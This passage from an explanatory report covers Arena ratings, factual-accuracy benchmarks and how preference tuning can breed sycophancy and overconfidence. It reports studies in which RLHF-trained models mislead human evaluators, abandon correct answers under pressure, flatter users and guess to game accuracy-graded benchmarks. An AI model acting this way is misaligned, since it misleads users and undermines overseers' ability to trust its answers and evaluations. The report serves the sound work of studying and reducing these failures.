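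This stage doesn't show what votes alone did to the models, because the agents also had extra training time, each ran only once, and the MiniMax agent didn't train on its battles at all. With only ten models, the true correlation could be moderately positive even though the measured one was −0.19.

The two stages show that the site's ratings are relative. NVIDIA Instruct was the same model in both, but its rating without style control fell from 1,182 to 1,134, while its benchmark scores did not change. The site sets the average rating at 1,000, so a model can lose points when other models improve.

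### Which abilities do votes reward?

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tried to work out which abilities lie behind a high Arena rating. They tested 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks and applied factor analysis, which psychologists use to find a few underlying traits in people's answers to many questions. If models that do well on one task also tend to do well on another, the method explains both results by a shared skill:

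score on a task ≈ loading₁ × skill₁ + … + loading₈ × skill₈ + a part specific to the task

A loading measures how strongly a task depends on a skill. Eight skills accounted for most of the pattern, and the researchers used language models to name each skill based on the tasks with the highest loadings on it.

Thirteen of the models also had Arena ratings. The average of a model's eight skills had a correlation of 0.73 with its rating, by coincidence the same figure as in RSI Arena. The separate skills differed a good deal:

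- General language understanding and specialized knowledge, such as medicine and law, matched the ratings closely.
- Precision, meaning exact figures and faithful summaries, matched them only weakly, as did graduate-level reasoning.
- Strict logical inference and avoiding bias tended to go with lower ratings.
- The remaining skills, such as understanding long documents, seemed to matter only when Arena's visitors asked for them.

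Two models with almost the same rating, 1,322 and 1,316, had very different strengths.

The reason voters reward some skills more than others is less certain. Maimon and colleagues suggest that voters reward fluency, brevity and apparent confidence because precision takes effort to check, but they didn't test this. The brevity claim conflicts with RSI Arena, where longer answers usually won. The finding on graduate-level reasoning may not generalize either. GPQA, the main task behind that skill, correlated weakly with Arena ratings in their study, while scores on GPQA Diamond had a correlation of 0.77 with votes in RSI Arena. Both results rest on very few models.

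### Tests of factual accuracy

SimpleQA, the factual test in Qwen's model card, has 4,326 questions. Developers usually report the share of correct answers, which treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

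Many models still guess. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of models built mainly for Arabic, compares models on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the test. Most of the open models and two of the three frontier models guessed on nearly every question they couldn't answer correctly.

AA-Omniscience makes wrong answers costly. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and the models can't search the web. Their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The test produces two scores besides accuracy:

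Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (all questions − correct)

In November 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore got about 49% of all questions wrong, which gives an index of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% correctly but made fewer errors, and its index of 4.8 was the highest of the 36 models tested.

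Models have improved quickly since then. Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing company behind AA-Omniscience, reported an index of 40 for Claude Fable 5 in June, and GPT-6 Astra later reached 44. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 with 79% of answers correct. At most 21% can be wrong, so its net score (the current name for the index) must be at least 79 − 21 = 58. The test has changed versions, so the older and newer figures may not be strictly comparable.

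The hallucination rate is misleading on its own, since a model can lower it by hardly ever answering. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed earlier in 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. How often a model declines is most useful for comparing models that know about the same amount. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave accurate descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama declined more often and hallucinated in 30% of its answers, compared with 59% for Gemma. GPT-5-mini declined half the questions in the same test, which would frustrate many users.

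AA-Omniscience has other limitations. All its questions are in English, many of its sources come from English-speaking countries, and GPT-5 helped write and filter the questions. A model that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth in November 2025.

Huang and colleagues used 600 of these questions in RSI Arena. NVIDIA Instruct, which voters had ranked first before style control, scored lowest, at −72.5. It must have got at least 72.5% of the questions wrong and at most 14% right. The agent-trained models scored between −66.5 and −45.2, and the base model scored −56.7. The base model's higher score than NVIDIA Instruct's doesn't mean it knew more, because it seldom gave coherent answers and the grader may have counted many of them as no answer.

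Among the ten agent-trained models, the correlation between AA-Omniscience and the human ratings in the published figures is only about 0.3, which could easily be chance. After the second stage, five of the ten factual scores had risen and five had fallen. Visitors asked for facts in only 13% of their questions, so their votes had little to do with this kind of knowledge. The measure of overall benchmark progress that had a 0.73 correlation with human ratings didn't include AA-Omniscience, because NVIDIA Instruct had no lead over the base model on that test.

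Accuracy on short questions is also a poor guide to accuracy in a biography or a medical explanation, which may contain dozens of claims. Long-form fact checking splits the answer into single claims and checks each against a source. FActScore, from 2023, does this for biographies and reports the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. A model can get a high share by writing very little, so LongFact, which Google researchers published in 2024, also rewards giving enough true claims.

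Suppose a reader wants about 40 facts. An answer with 17 true claims out of 20 has a precision of 85% and supplies 43% of the facts the reader wants. LongFact combines these two figures with a harmonic mean, which gives 57%. An answer with only four claims, all true, has perfect precision but scores 18%. Neither test detects whether an answer leaves out the one fact that matters most, and a checker may reject a true claim because it can't find a source. Results also depend on the topics and on how finely the checker splits the claims, so there is no single current score to compare with those for SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience.

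### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Capability benchmarks can make models less reliable too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models invent facts partly because most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A base model learns to produce plausible text, but it can't work out a fact such as a stranger's birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the data is true. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers who select models by accuracy have a reason not to teach it this.

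Right-or-wrong grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that guesses at 1,000 birthdays it doesn't know will get about three right and outscore a model that declines to answer, but it will also give users about 997 false dates.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, but even its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer with invented details. WildBench was also the test that best matched human votes in RSI Arena. Replacing benchmarks with preference scores therefore wouldn't necessarily stop models from guessing, since voters may also prefer a confident guess.

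The remedy they propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and declining earns 0, then a model with probability p of being right can expect:

expected score = p − L × (1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, answering pays only above 75% confidence. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points and should decline. A penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience, sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 article.)

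For the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and declines if its two answers disagree. The method lowered ordinary accuracy because it removed some correct answers along with the wrong ones. When the prompt stated the penalty for errors, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the method, all four models answered too often, even with the penalty stated in the prompt. At penalties of 3 and 9, they scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

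The experiment shows that the scoring rule can change which method looks better, but not how much of the guessing in released models comes from developers chasing accuracy scores. The recent gains on AA-Omniscience suggest that developers can improve reliability while most benchmarks still use right-or-wrong grading. AA-Omniscience is now part of Artificial Analysis's general ranking, the Intelligence Index. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend, since they want penalties in the main rankings and not only in specialist tests. Better knowledge alone won't remove the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that some questions have no answer a model could find, however capable it is, but that it can always decline to answer.

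The July Qwen model scored 54.3 on SimpleQA. If that is the usual percentage of correct answers, the model either declined the other 45.7% of the questions or got them wrong. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it would score −82.8 if it got all of those wrong and 54.3 if it declined them all. It would have to decline about 60% of them to score zero. Qwen's model card doesn't include the number it declined.

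## Why might training on preferences reduce accuracy?

Training on preferences might reduce accuracy because people can like an answer without knowing whether it is true. A preference label records only which answer someone chose. If people choose some false answers because those answers are agreeable, confident or well presented, training will make similar answers more common. This argument has four steps, and some have much better support than others.

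| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Raters can't check every claim | Well established |
| Raters respond to agreement, confidence, length and polish instead | Good for confident wording, mixed for the rest |
| The reward model learns these cues | Well established, though the direction of the length bias varies |
| Optimization makes answers with these cues more common | Proved for an idealized version of training, if the reward favors the cue |

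The argument also holds only if adding these cues is an easier way to earn reward than getting more facts right. A confident, well-organized answer can be accurate, and a model that became more confident only where it was right would please people without becoming less accurate.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) connect problems of this kind to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also caution that a symptom doesn't identify its cause. A model that flatters people may have learned to do so from raters' choices, from its original training text, or from the example answers used in instruction tuning.

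### What raters can judge

An annotator who compares two explanations of a tax rule can quickly see which is clearer, but finding out which is correct could take much longer. People can check code more easily because they can run it, but they still make many mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators misjudged 31.3% of a model's programs before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and 45.7% afterwards. They were also more likely to accept wrong programs as correct after RLHF.

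Raters who can't check an answer may judge it by its tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested this with answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and the assertive tone also distorted their judgments about errors. Their overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistency.

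Hedging is a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of models' hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones, so raters have some reason to distrust hedging. But 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. A rater who went by hedging alone to choose between a right answer and a wrong one would identify the wrong one only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

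Although hedging is only weakly linked to error, training on preferences can still teach a model to remove hedges instead of correcting errors. Hedged answers are wrong more often because models tend to hedge on harder questions. Deleting "I'm not sure" from an answer makes it look more reliable but doesn't make it more accurate.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Agreeing with users directly reduces a model's accuracy when the users are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2.

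To see whether preference data encourages this behavior, they took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of choices by crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

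Each φ is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does, while α is the feature's estimated weight. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6%, so agreement was somewhat favored in the data, along with many other qualities.

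That analysis can't separate flattery from justified agreement, because agreeing with a user who is right also counts as matching the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

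These crowdworkers had not stated the misconception themselves and couldn't look anything up. Their mistakes therefore show how persuasive a false answer can be, not how much people enjoy being agreed with. The test was also hard, because each false answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, has since narrowed the claim that people reward flattery. It used an AI grader to record how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a sample of 299 answers, the grader matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in three datasets.

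| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was reasonable, because an assistant should agree with valid factual claims. When users made such claims, the gap was 14.2 points in Chatbot Arena and 14.5 in HH-RLHF.

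The one exception was in Chatbot Arena, where the gap rose to 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morality or personal relationships. Users there may well want support in a quarrel even when they are wrong. For the same kind of claim, the gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred answers that pushed back. This exception is better evidence about flattery than about factual errors. On factual claims that experts dispute, the gaps were 7.8, 9.8 and 1.1 points, in the order of the table.

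So the data don't support the claim that people generally reward a model for endorsing falsehoods. But if most users in a dataset are right, annotators will often prefer agreement for good reason, and a reward model trained on their choices may learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it, because they examined the labels without training a reward model on them.

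### What the reward model adds

Reward models can give superficial features more weight than people do, even though the models are trained on people's choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, one at a time. They then compared people's choices between the versions with those of four reward models. On average, the exaggerated features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

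In the training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. They may have liked the list itself, or the better answers may have tended to contain lists. Either way, a reward model trained on these choices can score well by favoring lists, and if it does, it will also favor lists that add nothing.

Flattery followed a different pattern. People chose the flattering version about 50% of the time, and the reward models rated it higher about as often. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time. On this evidence, replacing human annotators with AI judges could make sycophancy worse, although these judges are now old and newer ones may behave differently.

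Confidence is perhaps the clearest case of a harmful cue. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that led a standard ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A good reward model that knows the subject should rank the possibilities like this:

correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

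All five models got the last comparison backwards, preferring a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. Hedging the correct answer also lowered their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. A model trained against such a reward could improve its score by removing expressions of doubt, even when it had no reason to be sure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the same effect with numbers, in an experiment by Leng and colleagues where reward models gave identical answers higher scores when they came with a higher stated confidence.

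The effect of length bias is less predictable. Fein and colleagues compared short and long correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 477 words. An older reward model favored the long ones, as expected. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalized length so much that they sometimes preferred a shorter wrong solution to a longer correct one. Using them to train a language model could reduce accuracy by making its answers too brief. *Reward Bias Substitution* also notes that some of the link between length and reward is legitimate, because longer answers can contain more useful information.

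In an experiment on misconceptions, the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a false answer that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. The plain corrections gave no explanation, though, so the reward model may have been giving higher scores to fuller answers. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

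### How optimization amplifies a small bias

Training can turn a modest preference in the reward model into a large change in behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves exactly when this happens for the usual KL-penalized objective. The result applies to any behavior, but the paper focuses on answers that endorse a user's false belief.

Let g be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that doesn't. As explained earlier, ideal training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z, where r is the reward and β is the KL weight. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's answers. The result follows in two steps:

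1. After training, the share of answers that endorse the belief is the starting model's average of g × exp(r/β), divided by Z.
2. Subtracting the original share, which is the average of g, leaves a covariance:

change in share = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is positive when answers that endorse the belief have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than the rest. Since Z is always positive, sycophancy grows exactly when this covariance is positive and shrinks exactly when it is negative. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL weight, so their exp(βr) is exp(r/β) here.)

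Suppose 30% of a model's answers endorse a user's false belief, and each earns 0.5 more reward than an answer that corrects it. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the weight of the endorsing answers by e^(0.5/0.5), or about 2.72, relative to the corrections. Their new share is

0.30 × 2.72 / (0.30 × 2.72 + 0.70) = 54%

If corrections earn 0.5 more instead, the share falls to 14%. The table shows the effect of other values of β.

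| KL weight β | Share after training if endorsing earns 0.5 more | Share after training if correcting earns 0.5 more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.3% |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters need to prefer the answer that agrees with the user only 62% of the time to produce a reward gap of 0.5. Optimization strengthens whichever tendency the reward already has, so preference tuning is also a powerful way to reduce sycophancy when the reward favors corrections.

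Knowing which answer raters usually prefer is not quite enough to predict whether answers that endorse a false claim will earn more reward on average than answers that correct it. When the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the average reward gap depends on the average log-odds of their preferences, which gives extra weight to overwhelming preferences. Suppose raters prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the false claim is absurd. Endorsing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, yet their average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections.

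Whether training makes a model endorse a false belief more or less often can also depend on how strongly the developer optimizes. Suppose every endorsing answer gets a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections get 0 and the other 10% are excellent and get 3. If 30% of answers endorse the belief at the start, weak optimization (β = 2) raises that share to 34%, because endorsing answers score higher on average. Stronger optimization (β = 0.5) cuts it to 7%, because the model mostly gives the excellent corrections. If a few false answers are exceptionally persuasive instead, weak optimization can lower the share and stronger optimization can raise it.

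Raters might favor agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues call this the author-coupling conjecture and have not tested it.

### Do real reward models favor the agreeing answer?

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models prefer agreement, because the theorem doesn't show this. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant by asking "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human choices.

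Reward models gave the average supportive answer a higher score than the average correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then tested whether this difference in reward predicted the effect of optimization. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger optimization, without any retraining. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. These answers came from a different model than the answers used to measure the reward difference, so the prediction carried over to new answers.

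On the other 60–70% of prompts, the reward models scored corrections higher, so optimization should have made answers to those prompts more truthful. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on how many prompts are in each group, how large the reward differences are, and how often the model already agrees with the user.

The measurement has some weaknesses. The model wrote one set of answers under instructions to support the user and the other under instructions to put accuracy first, so the two sets probably differed in tone as well as content. A reward model that scores an encouraging tone highly would then appear to favor agreement. At least one question, about the assistant's favorite color, contained no false belief to correct. The reward models were also much smaller than those commercial developers often use.

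Sharma and colleagues also found mixed results in earlier work. When they used Claude 2's reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers, the selected answers were less likely to change to suit the user or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and give biased feedback. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference tuning can't have been its only source.

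### AI judges can bring in the bias through their instructions

Using an AI judge can introduce a preference for agreement even without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by asking Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, yet some rubrics rewarded it. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

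They chose 20 values likely to have this effect and wrote two rubrics for each, one emphasizing the value and one emphasizing its opposite. They used each rubric to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, for 1,000 steps. On average, models trained with the emphasizing rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of answers, compared with 36.93% for those trained with the opposite rubrics, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. Training with a neutral rubric gave 37.89%. The difference was 0.34 points after 10 steps and was still growing when training ended.

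All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. This is good evidence that training on a well-meant rubric can make a model agree too readily, but the typical effect is probably smaller, because the researchers had searched for values that would show the problem. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, the differences went both ways.

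A user profile had a larger effect than these rubrics, without any further training. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A chat service that stores information about its users could therefore become more sycophantic even if its developer never changed the preference data.

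### A separate route to overconfidence

Preference tuning could also make a model overconfident when the raters have made no mistakes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, trace this risk to the DPO loss. That loss is −log σ(m), where the margin m is the gap between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. It pushes m upwards with a strength of

σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

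The push is 0.50 when the margin is 0, 0.12 when it is 2, and 0.007 when it is 5. It never reaches zero, so widening the margin always lowers the loss a little more.

Training a model to prefer one answer over another is harmless if the model has already learned why the chosen answer is right. But suppose the two answers name different birthplaces for an obscure footballer about whom the model has learned nothing. At first, it gives both towns about the same low probability. Training on this pair may teach it this footballer's birthplace, but not those of other obscure footballers. Huang and colleagues argue that the model reduces its loss by widening the gaps between the scores it gives to possible next words. On a new question, the wider gaps make whichever town is slightly ahead look nearly certain, even if it is wrong. The model becomes more confident without having learned more, so its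 calibration gets worse.

This can happen even though the objective with a fixed reward has a definite solution, such as the 88% in the example with two answers, because DPO has no fixed reward and infers one from the labels. If a pair has only one judgment in the data, the chosen answer has won every recorded comparison, and no finite margin fits that record exactly. If ten people had judged the pair and split 6–4, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 0.41 and would rise at any wider margin. A separate reward model has the same weakness because its loss has the same form.

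The proof shows that training tends to widen margins, but not how much they will widen in practice. Developers stop training long before a margin becomes infinite, and the tendency weakens quickly. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a single pass through the preference data left margins mostly below the level that worried them. Ten passes on a Mistral model widened the gap between its top two candidates for the next word from 3.61 to 4.51, which raises the odds in favor of the top candidate from about 37 to 1 to about 91 to 1. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters showed no such runaway growth.

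This kind of overconfidence is also harder to notice than a confident tone because it affects the model's internal probabilities, which users rarely see. Developers may use these probabilities to decide when the model should decline to answer. A model's answers could still include "I think" even if its probabilities no longer indicated when it was likely to be wrong.

### When preference tuning should leave accuracy intact

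The bias towards pleasing falsehoods should disappear if truthful answers reliably receive higher rewards. Sharma and colleagues tested this by selecting from 4,096 answers written by a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers picked by Claude 2's reward model still endorsed the false belief. A selector that always preferred truthful answers reduced this to about 25%, and presumably failed on the rest because the model had produced no truthful answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* similarly reports that a model trained with a more accurate reward gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

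Raters can supply such a reward if they have the time and tools to verify answers. So can a program that runs code, or a judge with a reliable reference answer. Even raters without these aids tend to choose correctly when the false claim is easy to recognize.

A model that already answers correctly and consistently also has some protection. If only 1% of its answers endorse the user's false belief, a reward advantage of 0.5 for those answers raises their share to just 2.7% when β is 0.5. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence in the right answer effectively eliminates the amplification, but their formula supports this only if optimization is moderate or the model never endorses the belief. Under stronger optimization, with β at 0.1, the same advantage would raise the share from 1% to 60%.

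If Qwen kept its April mix of rewards for the July model, any loss of accuracy from raters' biases is more likely in open-ended answers, such as advice and long explanations, than in short factual ones. A reader can easily miss one false sentence in an open-ended answer. SimpleQA tests only short factual answers.

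## Does preference tuning make models less accurate in practice?

Preference tuning can make a model less accurate. The better-supported risks are that the model becomes overconfident in its wrong answers and that it changes correct answers when a user objects. There is little evidence that preference tuning usually makes models forget facts.

Studies often group these outcomes under words such as "hallucination" or "reliability". Suppose a user asks for the capital of Saskatchewan, which is Regina. A model that has lost the fact answers Saskatoon. An overconfident model also answers Saskatoon, but assigns it a probability of 99% when it should be unsure. A model that yields too easily answers Regina, then switches to Saskatoon when the user insists.

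Few developers release versions of a model from just before and just after preference tuning, so many studies compare a base model with a finished assistant. The differences they measure therefore include the effects of other training stages.

### Opposite effects in a single model

The Allen Institute for AI released a version of its Olmo 3 7B model from each stage of post-training, so other researchers could measure the effect of preference tuning. The preference-tuning stage, DPO, made the model better on some tests and worse on others.

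*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* tested how often models abandon a correct answer when challenged. The researchers chose 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, that every model in the study answered correctly. They challenged each answer with 11 different replies, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The instruction-tuned model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. After direct preference optimization (DPO), it switched 32% of the time, and the rate stayed about the same after the reinforcement learning that followed.

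The model had already answered every question correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain these errors. But a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on this test, even though real users are sometimes right to object.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers. They asked the model for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages and for descriptions of 500 other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. An AI model then checked each claim against Wikipedia or Google results.

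| Olmo 3 7B after | Biographies declined | Supported claims in biographies | Other subjects declined | Supported claims on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 9 | 4,638 (30.7%) | 7 | 6,939 (77.9%) |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 (45.7%) | 25 | 7,566 (76.6%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 (51.8%) | 29 | 7,235 (78.5%) |

DPO made the model much more reliable on biographies, mainly because it began to decline some requests. Total unsupported claims fell by about 40%, from roughly 10,500 to 6,200. But the biographies it still wrote had about 21 unsupported claims each, the same as before, while supported claims rose from 9 to about 17 each. Some of that gain probably comes from the model declining to write about the people it knows least about.

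On the other subjects, the model rarely declined to answer. DPO added about 630 supported claims and 340 unsupported ones, so the share of supported claims fell by just over one percentage point.

*Olmo 3* reports applying DPO to a development version of the 7B model. The model's score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers, rose from 23.8 to 49.8. Its knowledge seems to have survived, as its MMLU score rose from 67.6 to 69.4. Of the nine benchmarks listed for this comparison, only IFEval showed a drop, of 0.2 points. A researcher could therefore conclude that DPO had made the model either more accurate or less accurate, depending on the test.

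### Do models know less afterwards?

Few sources report both a preference score and a knowledge score for the same stage of training. In the cases below, the preference score rises clearly while the knowledge score barely changes.

| Model | Stage | Preference score | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B (development version) | DPO | AlpacaEval: 23.8 → 49.8 | MMLU: 67.6 → 69.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, non-thinking mode | General reinforcement learning | Arena-Hard: 88.5 → 92.8 | MMLU-Redux: 86.7 → 85.7 |
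| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | General reinforcement learning | Arena-Hard: 89.4 → 93.8 | MMLU-Redux: 91.0 → 90.9 |

Only the Olmo row isolates preference tuning. Qwen's general reinforcement learning stage also rewarded correct answers to questions with a reference answer, which may have offset some harm to accuracy. That stage raised Qwen's score on an internal test of noticing false premises by 2 points in non-thinking mode and 7 in thinking mode.

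The Qwen team did see losses on difficult problems. Over the last two training stages, the model's score in thinking mode fell from 83.8 to 81.4 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 68.4 to 65.7 on a coding test. The team suspected that training on a wider range of tasks had weakened the model's specialized skills. They accepted the loss in exchange for versatility, a trade-off that only partly involves preferences.

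*EngGPT2* (2026) reports gains from a stage called APO, which is apparently anchored preference optimization, a relative of DPO. The model's score rose from 50.7 to 57.3 on MMLU-Pro and from 53 to 70 on competition mathematics. It rose less on MMLU-Redux, which depends more on recall, from 73.2 to 75.5. The preference pairs may have improved the model's reasoning more than its factual knowledge.

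The effect on accuracy depends a lot on which preference pairs a developer uses. The Olmo team tried several sets on the same starting model. In one set, GPT-4.1 judged answers that mostly came from strong models. Those pairs raised AlpacaEval to 47.5, almost as high as the final set did, but they left MMLU unchanged and lowered a coding score from 17.9 to 14.7. The final set raised the coding score to 21.1, a difference between the sets that a developer would hardly have noticed from AlpacaEval alone.

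The amount of data matters too. In the Olmo team's experiments, scores on AlpacaEval and a logic test peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, and adding more either did not help or lowered them.

In one case, the Olmo team knowingly gave up some accuracy to make the model more pleasant to use. The team filtered its conversational pairs so that chosen answers were not much longer than rejected ones, which made the model more concise. In informal trials, the team almost always preferred the concise version, although it did worse on mathematics tests where longer reasoning helps. But after the final round of reinforcement learning, the version that started out concise performed better.

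### More confident mistakes

Post-training can worsen a model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy, without making the model less accurate. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the base model with the post-trained one. They averaged 73.7% and 74.0% on multiple-choice exam questions, but on a sample of MMLU questions, the calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training. To calculate this error, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, so 0.074 means an average gap of about 7 percentage points.

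Huang and colleagues measured a larger effect in *The Alignment Paradox*. They gave 22,267 trivia questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model had given its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. The instruction-tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. They were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate in the main results.

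For example, Mistral 7B Instruct named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with 99.2% confidence. Two annotators reviewed 500 confident errors and confirmed that 493 were plainly false. About 68% of the errors came back unchanged when the researchers sampled more answers, so asking again would not have exposed most of them.

Instruction-tuned models were more confident in general, so they also gave more confident correct answers, but their confident errors increased faster. The share of Qwen3 8B's confident answers that were wrong rose from 2.6% in the base version to 25.6% in the instruction-tuned version. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 2.6% to 10.7%.

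The evidence for the reported loss of accuracy is much weaker, because results in the paper's appendix suggest the opposite. The appendix reports the two sets of questions separately, and the table below combines them, weighted by the size of each set.

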